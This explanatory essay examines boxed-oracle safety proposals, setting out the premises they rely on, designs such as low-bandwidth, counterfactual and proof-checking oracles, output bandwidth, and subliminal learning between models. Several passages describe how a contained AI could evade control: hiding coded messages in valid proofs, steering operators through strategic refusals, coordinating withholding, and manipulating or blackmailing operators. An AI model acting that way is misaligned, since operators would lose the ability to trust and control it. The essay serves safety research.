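# The assumptions behind boxed-oracle safety arguments, and which of them fail in practice

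## What a boxed oracle is, and how today's language models compare

A boxed oracle is a powerful artificial intelligence that its makers seal off from the world and allow only to answer questions. Nobody has built a full version, which would contain a machine far more intelligent than any person. The proposal dates from the 1980s, and people who worry about such machines keep returning to it because it seems to offer the use of a great intelligence without the danger of letting it act. Its safety depends on assumptions about the machine, the box and the people who ask the questions. For decades people could only argue about these. Commercial language models, the systems behind chatbots, now answer questions for a large part of the public, and their behavior is evidence about many of those assumptions.

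An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI system whose only intended effect on the world is through its answers to questions. (Computer scientists also use the word for an unrelated idea, an imaginary black box that solves a given problem instantly.) The *box* is the set of physical and software barriers meant to make those answers the oracle's only way to affect anything, such as a locked room with one screen and no network connection. The two are separable, because calling a system an oracle restricts its purpose, while boxing it restricts what it can reach. According to Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, most people who discuss oracles also assume a box, and some treat the two subjects as one.

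An *operator* is a person who puts questions to the oracle, reads the answers and decides what to do with them. A *checker* is a program, person or model that accepts or rejects an answer before anyone uses it. An *episode* is one question and its answer, which the designers treat as complete before the next begins. The boundary between episodes matters for safety. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls for an oracle that pursues only the reward for its next output, because a system that also pursued later rewards could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

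*Escape* is any outcome in which the system gains influence that its operators did not mean to give it, whether or not it breaks out of its computer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even a perfectly boxed oracle affects the world through its answers, and it might use them to trick, bribe or blackmail the operators into giving it more control.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the oracle with three other kinds of AI: the genie, the sovereign and the tool. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to the chapter, gives his definitions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A *sovereign* acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. A *tool* differs from the others mainly because it does not pursue goals. If a bridge were failing, an oracle would tell people how to repair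 it, a genie would repair it when told to, and a sovereign would look after bridges as it saw fit. Bostrom thinks the line between genies and sovereigns is a fine one. He also thinks each kind could more or less imitate the others, so the choice between them matters for control but makes little difference to what the machine could finally achieve. For example, if people follow an oracle's blueprints without understanding them, the result is much the same as if a genie had carried them out. Internally, an oracle could be a mere tool with no goals, or an agent with goals of its own that can act only by answering.

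### Where the idea came from

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intellect would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, later argued that people could use such machines safely by constraining them with rules or physical confinement and examining their results.

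In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reported Drexler's proposal and rejected it. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. He also objected to the version that builds rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted machines, and competition would then favour the dangerous ones.

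Bostrom later coined the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an article on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place. By 2008 the proposal was common enough for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to complain that people kept reinventing it. The proposal is appealing because a machine needs some means to do harm, such as money, machinery or a network connection, and the box takes those away. Much of what people want from a highly intelligent machine, such as a proof, a diagnosis or the design of a drug, is information that it can give as text, and people can then decide what to do with it.

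Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, disputes the usual argument for oracles, which is that a machine that only answers questions would not need to share human values because it would not need goals. He argues that good answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the system has to decide what to learn and which lines of thought to follow to find one, and that this is already a powerful search directed at a target. He thinks people overlook this because a person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not notice wanting anything. His argument is strongest against the claim that an oracle needs no goals at all, but it does not show which goals an oracle would have.

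The first long academic treatment was *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. The paper reviews methods of control, including physical security and ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy, and discusses the psychological weaknesses that an oracle might exploit in its operators. It concludes that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Bostrom's book adds that whoever asks the questions could still misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended.

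### How a language model is made and used

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are typically a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. In the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. The formula has no separate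 term for questions or answers. The result is close to a "Predictor" in LessWrong's list of oracle types, a system that takes in data and gives probabilities for what further data will look like.

A second stage of training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, each gets a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers, or from a second model that imitates those people's judgements. For mathematics and programming, they often come from automatic tests.

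A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. The *context* changes from one conversation to the next. It consists of all the text the model receives as input while writing: the company's standing instructions, the user's messages and files, and the model's own replies so far. Current models usually write out long reasoning before the reply that the user sees.

Companies then connect the model to other software. With retrieval, software looks up documents and copies their text into the context. With tools, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a short program, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text. When this cycle repeats many times to complete a task, with no person approving each step, people call the system an agent. The model itself still produces only tokens, and the software that receives them determines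 whether they become a sentence on a screen or a payment from a bank account. A bare language model is therefore fairly close to an oracle, while the same model with tools fits Bostrom's description of a genie, a system that carries out a command and then waits for the next one.

### One question put to both

Suppose a county engineer wants to ask, "What is the cheapest way to keep the Mill Street bridge open for another ten years?"

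She first takes the question to an oracle of the kind Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind, with some details from Armstrong and O'Rourke's later designs. The machine sits in a sealed facility with a small staff of operators. One of them types in the question and any inspection records the staff have chosen to supply. The machine has no connection to anything outside while it computes. It gives one answer, perhaps chosen from a list of repair methods the staff drew up beforehand, and a checker reviews it before the engineer sees it. The staff then shut the machine down, which ends the episode, and the next question starts afresh.

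In late 2026 she would more likely open a commercial assistant. Before she types anything, its context already holds instructions from the company that runs it, and may also hold notes from her earlier conversations. The assistant searches the web and reads a manufacturer's brochure, a state manual and a forum thread, so strangers have written part of its input. Before it answers, it sends queries to other companies' servers and runs a load calculation on a rented computer. If she has connected it to the county's files, it can open them and perhaps change them.

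The answer is several pages long and includes a comparison of repair methods, a spreadsheet of costs and a draft email to a contractor. The assistant can also send the email if the engineer allows it, or if she turned on that setting months ago and forgot. Automatic filters screen the exchange for certain kinds of dangerous content, but no checker tests whether the repair would hold, so the engineer has to do that herself.

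The exchange has no clear end either. When she asks for something cheaper, the model's first answer becomes part of the context for its second. The model may save a note for next time, and depending on her settings, the company may use the exchange to train a later model. Meanwhile, other copies of the model are answering many other people. In both cases, her question assumes that the bridge should stay open.

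A sealed facility might have a dozen operators, but today's language models have far more. In a two-year study by the polling company Gallup and two partner organisations, 28% of US employees said they use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026). Many of these people are operators in the sense defined above, because they ask, read the answer and decide what to do about it. Frequent users at work told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026), which suggests that the assistant's answers have replaced some of that work.

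### What present models can show

An assistant of this kind differs from a boxed oracle at nearly every step, and a superintelligence might not be a language model at all, so it is fair to question how much one can show about the other. A participant in Grace's reading group proposed studying everyday analogues, with search engines as oracles, industrial robots as genies and automated trading systems as sovereigns. He conceded that such evidence does not account for the leap from those systems to superintelligence, but thought it "may be better than nothing". Language models deserve more weight than those analogues because they take open questions in ordinary language and people act on their replies.

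Today's language models can provide much stronger evidence against a boxed-oracle assumption than for it. For example, if a present-day model can lead users to accept bad answers without any intent to manipulate them, then the assumption that operators will judge an oracle's answers on their merits is doubtful, because a more capable system could presumably do at least as much. If users reject the bad answers, this shows only that they can resist this model, which may not have been very persuasive. A later model may be more so.

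Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle with at least one possible output that would eventually lead to its release. They start from this hardest case largely because a design that is safe there should also be safe with weaker systems, whereas success with a weak system doesn't show that the design would hold for a stronger one. Vinge's prisoner example illustrates the problem with differences in thinking speed. A guard who has outwitted prisoners who think as fast as he does has learned little about containing one who gets a year to think for every half-minute of the guard's.

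Some failures of today's models are better evidence about a boxed superintelligence than others. A model that gets the load calculation wrong is poor evidence, because a superintelligence would presumably get it right. Failures that come from the people or the arrangement are more informative, for instance when the engineer does not check long answers, or when training rewarded replies that people liked and some of those were false. More intelligence in the machine does not fix these problems, and it may make the bad answers harder to spot. A failure that depends on web access is no evidence about a machine that has none, although companies' readiness to give their assistants web access is some evidence about how long the owners of a boxed machine would keep it offline.

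## The safety argument set out premise by premise

Between them, the proposals for boxed oracles rely on eight premises. Most designs try to do without one or two. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. *Limited output.* The oracle can choose only among answers that would not lead to its escape, whichever one it picks.
2. *No side effects.* While it computes, the system changes nothing outside the box except by giving its answer.
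3. *Trusted inputs.* Everything the oracle reads comes from its operators or from sources they have good reason to trust.
4. *Separate episodes.* Neither memory nor reward carries over from one question to the next.
5. *No motive beyond the reward.* The oracle picks its answer only to get the highest reward for that one answer.
6. *A sound checker.* Whatever accepts or scores the answers never passes a wrong one, and the oracle cannot tamper with it.
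7. *Honest questions.* The operators ask what they really want to know, and the question takes nothing false for granted.
8. *Operators who resist persuasion.* The people who read an answer judge it on its merits, and no wording would get them to give the system more control.

The conclusion is that the operators can read the answers and act on them without giving unintended influence to the oracle or anyone working through it.

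If the oracle has no side effects, it can affect the world only through its answer, and the other premises deal with that answer. A limit on output restricts what the oracle could do with it. If episodes are separate and the oracle's only motive is the reward, it has no reason to misuse the answer. The checker and the operators are meant to stop a bad answer from doing harm if the oracle gives one anyway. The premises of trusted inputs and honest questions concern the people around the oracle, who might plant something in what it reads or ask it for the wrong thing.

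The simplest oracle can write any text, and a person reads it. Its output has no limit and goes through no checker, so if the oracle has a motive of its own, safety depends entirely on the operators' resistance to persuasion. Engineers can do little about that resistance, and more elaborate designs try to make safety depend on something else.

### An oracle with one way out

Armstrong and O'Rourke reduce the danger to a single decision. After someone asks a question, the oracle picks one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Outputs o₁ to oₙ end the episode. Output e gets the oracle out of its box, by a route the model doesn't specify, and escape brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward therefore picks e.

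If we assume that such an output exists, we give up premise 8 from the start. A designer can then either remove e from the allowed outputs or ensure that choosing it earns no reward.

### A list of safe answers

The low-bandwidth oracle may still prefer to escape, but e is not among its options. The operators draw up a list L of answers they believe are safe, and the oracle can only pick from that list. At the extreme, L contains just "yes" and "no". For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allowing only messages shorter than K.

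The reward tells the oracle what the operators want to know. Suppose L names five companies, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. When the week is over, the operators rank the companies and pay the oracle

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the one it named. Naming the best company earns 1, the worst 0 and the third of five 0.5. The reward can also rest on the operators' own judgement. To learn which of several research projects is most promising, they could fund the oracle's choice along with another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

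The list protects only against answers that are dangerous on their own. Harmless answers, from one oracle or several, can still combine into a dangerous one, so this design also needs premises 4 and 5.

Another problem is that the operators read the answer before the week is over. If they buy the shares that the oracle named, the price rises, and the prediction comes true partly because the oracle made it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a more harmful example. A respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system is rewarded for a correct prediction.

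Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the answer that would have scored best if the oracle gave no answer still scores best after it answers. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle's answer then determines what happens.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle leaves e on the menu and makes it worthless. Most of the time, the operators shut the oracle down as soon as it has answered, give it a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic scorer keeps a hidden copy, waits for events to settle the question, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In symbols,

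R′ = I_E × R,

where R is the ordinary reward for accuracy, E is the event of erasure, and I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not.

An escape message works only if somebody reads it, and the oracle's reward is zero whenever somebody does. Everitt and colleagues call this case "read mode". In the other case, "reward mode", the oracle can earn a reward but nobody reads its answer. The oracle still has a reason to be accurate, because any given answer might be one that the system erases unread.

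The scorer needs a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the true expected value of the quantity in question. One such rule is minus the squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)², where F is the quantity, say a share price, and o is the oracle's answer. If the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, answering 15 has an expected score of −25, while answering 10 has an expected score of −50. In general, writing 𝔼 for expected value, the expected score after an erasure splits into two parts:

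𝔼[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (𝔼[F | E] − o)²

The first part, the variance, measures how much the price might vary. The oracle cannot change it, because nobody reads an erased answer. The second part is never above zero, and it reaches zero when o = 𝔼[F | E]. Answers that people do read add nothing to the total, so the oracle does best overall by reporting the expected price given that nobody reads its answer.

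The mathematics holds only if the oracle's sole goal is its reward. An oracle that valued freedom for its own sake could send e and lose nothing it cared about. The scorer must also be immune to manipulation by the oracle and able to settle the question without the oracle's help. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

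*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) replaces real erasures with an assumption in the oracle's planning. The oracle plans as if its screen will stay blank, although people always read it. No answers are lost to erasure, but the oracle has to predict a situation that never appears in its records, whereas real erasures would supply some examples.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

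Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle on 26 invented companies. If nobody sees the oracle's prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people see the prediction, the profit is 70% of 26 − i plus 60% of the predicted profit. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased answers.

The oracle's error fell to zero on the erased answers but not on the answers people saw. For example, if a company would have made a profit of 6 on its own, the oracle predicts 6, but after people read the prediction, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

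An oracle scored on the published predictions would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would be correct, but publishing it would have raised the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle avoids this, but its predictions are wrong when people read them. The experiment is best taken as an illustration of the arithmetic. The network was too small to manipulate anyone, so its good behavior is no evidence of how a system capable of manipulation would behave.

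In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to counterfactual questions because someone who has just read an answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. The alternative is to ask for a prediction that stays true once people have heard it, but there may be several of those. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 would make that the true probability. An announcement of 0.8 would also stay true, though precariously. Whichever number the oracle gives, it makes a decision about her company that she never asked it to make. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even a purely predictive AI would have this freedom to choose.

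Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. Roughly, the set starts with the probability of success if the oracle gave no answer. The oracle then adds every probability that would result if people acted on all or part of the set so far, and repeats this until there are no new probabilities to add. If it estimates people's reactions honestly, it has no choice about what to report. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training a predictor to have no stake in outcomes, and leaving any choice that depends on consequences to separate code with audited criteria.

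Forecasting is probably where present AI systems come closest to doing the counterfactual oracle's job, but nobody seems to use anything like erasure. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The people who run a bot can read its forecast long before the event that decides its score, and some people trade on such forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. One more election forecast presumably has little effect on the election, but the effect would matter more if a large share of investors or voters came to follow the same forecaster.

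### Letting out only what a checker has passed

When a simple program can check the answer to a question, a designer can put that program between the oracle and the operators. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed doing this with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer run a program while the program and its results stay encrypted. An automatic test checks the AI's output while it is still encrypted. The operators first decrypt a single bit showing whether the output passed, and decrypt the output itself only if it did.

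If the problem has only one correct answer, the AI can give that answer or nothing, but if it has several, the AI can influence the operators by choosing among them. For example, a valid proof of a theorem might also contain a coded threat.

In a second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano tried to remove this choice. The checker now reports only whether it received a valid proof of the kind requested, and always after the same interval, say ten minutes, so the AI cannot send signals through its timing. The operators ask for a proof one symbol long, then two symbols, and so on until the checker reports a valid one. Then they work out the proof one symbol at a time, putting each question to a fresh AI. The result is the shortest valid proof or, if several are equally short, the one that comes first alphabetically.

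Suppose that the shortest valid proofs of some theorem, written in binary, are 011, 101 and 110, and that the AI would like the operators to have 110. If they ask for a proof of length three beginning with 0, the AI can succeed only by giving them 011, even though it prefers 110, because neither of the other two proofs begins with 0.

The AI cannot fake a yes, because the checker requires a proof, but it can fake a no by withholding one. If the operators ask for a proof beginning with 0, then one beginning with 10, and the AI withholds both, they arrive at 110 and the AI has regained its choice of proof.

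Christiano proposed rewarding each AI for producing a proof and punishing it for failing, so that none would gain by holding one back. Commenters replied that AIs in the same position could coordinate without communicating, by each working out what the others would do, and that some would accept the punishment so that a later one could escape. Christiano argued that an AI with the right goals would not make that sacrifice. He later conceded that he had no way to prove this about a rational agent, and added to his post that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

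Later versions borrow from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to solve or check. An *NP-oracle* handles yes-or-no questions for which short evidence can quickly confirm a "yes". For example, a proposed route can confirm that some route through a given set of cities is shorter than 500 miles, because its distances can be added up. The checker reports that the evidence is good and then discards it. However, missing evidence doesn't prove that the answer is "no", so the oracle can still mislead by falsely refusing to provide any.

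An *IP-oracle*, short for interactive proof, closes that gap. The checker questions the AI over many rounds, using random numbers that the AI cannot see. A checker with modest computing power can in principle verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. This includes claims that something does not exist. To lead the operators to 110 in the binary example, the AI would have to prove that no valid three-symbol proof begins with 0. That claim is false, so the AI has almost no chance of convincing the checker, and the box releases either the predetermined answer or nothing.

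The AI can still let the whole search fail, which looks to the operators like an honest failure on a hard problem. It could steer the operators towards a project it favours by solving some questions and failing at others. They could commit to a fixed series of questions in advance, but then they would have to know what to ask before they had learned anything. The forum post *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment* suggests shutting the AI down if it gives up on more than 1% of questions. This limits the number of strategic failures, but the AI still chooses where to use them, and an honest AI would also exceed the limit once the problems became hard enough.

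The table shows which premises each design needs, leaving aside bugs in the checker.

| Premise | Free text | Low-bandwidth | Counterfactual | Proof-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited output | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2. No side effects | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Trusted inputs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4. Separate episodes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. No motive beyond the reward | yes | yes | yes | yes |
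| 6. A sound checker | no | no | yes | yes |
| 7. Honest questions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 8. Operators who resist persuasion | yes | no | no | no |

Proof-checking doesn't need trusted inputs, because material that a stranger plants in the AI's reading can't make a false proof valid. It needs separate episodes and a limited motive only because the AI can refuse to give a proof. All three of the more elaborate designs still rely on the operators to ask the right question, though not to resist persuasion.

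### Whether a safe answer can matter

Yudkowsky objects that an oracle restricted in these ways would be safe but useless. His argument appears in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expects several groups to be able to build a dangerous AI within a couple of years of the first group. A safe system therefore solves the problem, he argues, only if it can do something drastic enough to stop the others, which he calls a pivotal act. Any plan for such an act would have to rely on facts about the world that people do not know, since otherwise they could carry it out without the AI. But without knowing those facts, they cannot work out what the plan would do by reading it. He concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and possible for people to check first.

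Christiano hoped that a boxed AI might design a successor that people could verify to be friendly. In the 2010 comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Yudkowsky said it was very unlikely that people would learn to verify a hostile AI's design as friendly before they could build a friendly AI themselves.

His argument is weakest in mathematics, where checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. It is much stronger for plans that work through the physical world or other people's decisions, because no formal test covers all their consequences. Machine designs fall in between. A checker could confirm that a design meets a written specification, but somebody has to write a specification that leaves out nothing important.

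He also sets a very high standard. An oracle that only proved theorems and found software flaws could be very useful even if it didn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. The objection counts most against those who offer the boxed oracle as a solution to the whole problem, and less against those who only want safe advice from a powerful machine.

### Three ways a premise can fail

A premise is *absent* if nobody has put it in place. In AI forecasting, for example, forecasters do not erase a random share of their answers. Such an absence is evidence about what people are willing to build and pay for, but not about whether the safeguard would have worked.

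A premise is *broken* if someone built the safeguard it describes and the safeguard failed, as when a bug in a proof checker lets a false proof through. These failures are the best evidence of how strong a safeguard is. Operators may be able to repair the safeguard, but a more capable system might find the next weakness before they do.

A premise is *insufficient* if it holds and harm still follows. Even if no answer on a list would free the oracle, one of the answers can still bankrupt a company. A proof can pass a perfect checker and still contain a coded message. Strengthening the safeguard does not help in these cases, because it already works as intended.

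These three failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose the county engineer follows an AI's advice on the Mill Street bridge and the bridge collapses. There may have been no checker, or the checker may have missed an error in the load calculation. Or the checker may have been right to pass the calculation, but the engineer had asked how to keep the bridge open when she should have asked whether to close it.

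## How much a limited answer can carry

The first premise of the safety argument is that the oracle's output is limited. This seems easiest to achieve when the oracle can choose among only a few short answers, because it is hard to bribe or deceive anyone in one word.

*Output bandwidth* is how many bits of information the oracle can choose to send through its answers. A single answer chosen from n possible answers carries log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries 1 bit. Ten yes-or-no answers carry 10 bits, enough to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages.

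The count has to include everything the operators can notice. If the oracle can also reply "undetermined", it has three choices, which can carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. If it can choose when to reply, the delay carries information too.

### From one word to a page

A language model's answer can carry far more information. If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 200,000, one token can carry up to log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits. An answer of 500 tokens, a little less than a page, can carry up to about 8,800 bits.

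Nearly all of those token sequences are gibberish, and an oracle that sent gibberish would give itself away. To pass as an ordinary reply, an answer has to continue naturally at every point, and there are usually only a few natural ways to continue. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many. They started from the *entropy* of a model's answers, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to specify which answer the model gave, for someone who already knows how likely each one was. If answers of N tokens have an entropy of H bits, then

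B = 2^(H/N)

is the "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. Turned round, the formula gives H = N log₂ B.

A large Llama 3 chat model had a branching factor of 1.28 on science and mathematics test questions, or about 180 bits for 500 tokens. Stories leave more freedom, and another openly released model had a branching factor of 2.17 when writing them, or about 560 bits for the same length. Before assistant training, that model's branching factor on stories was 4.05, or about 1,000 bits, so the training removed almost half of its bandwidth as a by-product.

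These figures are rough. They come from models released in 2023 and 2024, with sampling settings that discard the least likely tokens and that differed between the two tasks. They also reflect how a model normally writes, and a much better writer might find many more continuations that a reader would accept as natural. Only the 8,800 bits is therefore a true upper limit.

| Output | Bits | Distinct messages |
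|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| Limit in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example | 5 | 32 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 | 1,024 |
| 500 tokens, test question | about 180 | about 10⁵⁴ |
| 500 tokens, story | about 560 | about 10¹⁶⁸ |
| 500 tokens, any sequence | about 8,800 | about 10²⁶⁵⁰ |

Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose, as an illustration, that operators trust any message of up to 5 bits. Such a limit would be strict, because 5 bits allow only 32 possible messages, enough to send a single letter of the alphabet or one of a few punctuation marks. A single token can carry three times the limit, and a 500-token answer carries about 36 times the limit even on the lowest estimate in the table. In their example the question has 1,024 possible answers, so the operators are tempted to ask two oracles for 5 bits each. That is safe only if they can verify the first half of the answer before they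 ask for the second.

Limiting an answer to a few bits helps mainly because people can read every possible message in advance. At one a minute, the 32 messages possible with 5 bits take half an hour to read, and the 1,024 possible with 10 bits take about 17 hours. With 20 bits there are about a million messages, which would take two years of nonstop reading. When there are too many messages to read, the operators have to rely on a general belief that no message so short could do harm, and it is hard to see how anyone would establish that.

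### What a single bit can decide

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered limiting an oracle's output, on the grounds that an oracle that can say very little has little room to manipulate anyone. But they also objected that even a run of "undetermined" answers can steer research.

Suppose an institute asks an oracle whether each of ten lines of research is likely to succeed. The oracle replies "undetermined" to nine of them and "yes" to the tenth, and the institute funds the tenth. The oracle has then chosen the research programme without anyone reading anything persuasive. It could do this without telling an outright lie, much like the strategic refusals that are a problem for the proof-checking designs. The bits also add up over many questions. At 200 questions a year with three possible replies each, the oracle sends up to 317 bits a year, more than the estimate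 for a 500-token answer to a test question.

Bandwidth measures how many answers the oracle can choose from, not how much harm an answer can do. Let H(a) now stand for the harm that follows if the operators act on answer a from the list L. The bandwidth is log₂ |L|, but the worst case is the largest value of H(a) on the list, and even a list of two can include the most harmful answer. If the county engineer asks whether the Mill Street bridge can carry a loaded school bus, a false "yes" is as deadly as a twenty-page report that reaches the same conclusion.

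A single bit is enough to free the oracle if the operators ask whether it would be safe to connect the oracle to the internet and mean to act on the reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a "yes" or a "no" would free the oracle, but that depends on the question.

Short answers still have an advantage. When only two are possible, the operators can decide beforehand what they will do after each, and drop the question if either result would be unacceptable. A long answer may propose a course of action they had never considered, which they must then judge after reading the oracle's case for it. So a tight limit works well when every answer leads to something people would be content to do anyway, such as hiring one of two reliable contractors. It does little when acting on an answer is acceptable only if the answer is true, as is the case for many of the questions people would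 want to ask an oracle.

### Signals that readers cannot see

Reading every message in advance helps only if readers can tell what a message contains. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which one language model's traits passed to another through data that seemed unrelated to those traits.

The experiment uses a "teacher" model and a "student" model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated it with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal and to let this show in its answers, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removed every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then gave the student, which never saw the instruction about the animal, further training on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Finally,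 they asked for its favourite animal in 50 wordings and collected 100 replies to each.

When the animal was a wolf, the share of replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The student was a version of Alibaba's Qwen model family, and its standing instruction in both training and the test said that it was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers removed that instruction for the test, the figure fell to 12.9%.

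Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the two models to start from the same weights. Making a model love wolves changes its weights, which slightly changes everything it writes, including its numbers. A student with the same starting weights learns to imitate those numbers partly by making the same change, so it comes to love wolves too. In a student with different starting weights, the change that reproduces the numbers need not have anything to do with wolves. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

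Later experiments mostly support this condition, though not as a strict rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests in which Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated models, each learned from numbers the other had generated. Neither model's preference for any of the three animals tested rose by more than 1.3 percentage points.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of trials on small models, which found transfer even between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain among those was 35.3 points. When the two models differed in starting weights and training data order, 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The largest gain in that group was 61.1 points, so operators could not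 count on a different base model to prevent transfer.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a common, low-compute way to adapt a model that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when this addition was of moderate size and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues then produced it while training all the weights of a small model. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, but it is clearly fragile. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), it was strong in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. The effect also doesn't seem to build up over time. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits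 as each generation of models trained the next, and the traits generally faded or held steady.

Two of the findings bear on throttling. When the replication in open-weight models narrowed the range of answers the teacher could give in the number task, transmission became stronger. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In three versions of one small model, these shuffled lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect, although in another model family they kept at most 36%. Much of the signal can therefore be a slight preference for certain numbers, spread over thousands of lists. Someone who inspects a single list will find nothing wrong with it, and neither will a checker that looks at one answer at a time.

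This is not evidence against a 5-bit limit on a single answer, because 10,000 lists could carry about a million bits if each held ten three-digit numbers. The recipient was also a model in training, and nothing suggests that such numbers affect a person who reads them. An oracle's owners would face the danger if they later used its answers to train another model. Developers already train models on other models' output, and prose may carry traits further than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered prose. A model could also deliberately hide a message in ordinary-looking text, and a length limit would reduce the size of the message but would not reveal it.

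### Limits that protect model weights

In practice, companies limit outgoing data mainly to prevent theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold its models' weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere without the company's safeguards. The weight files are so large that copying them through a restricted connection takes a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice and block the traffic.

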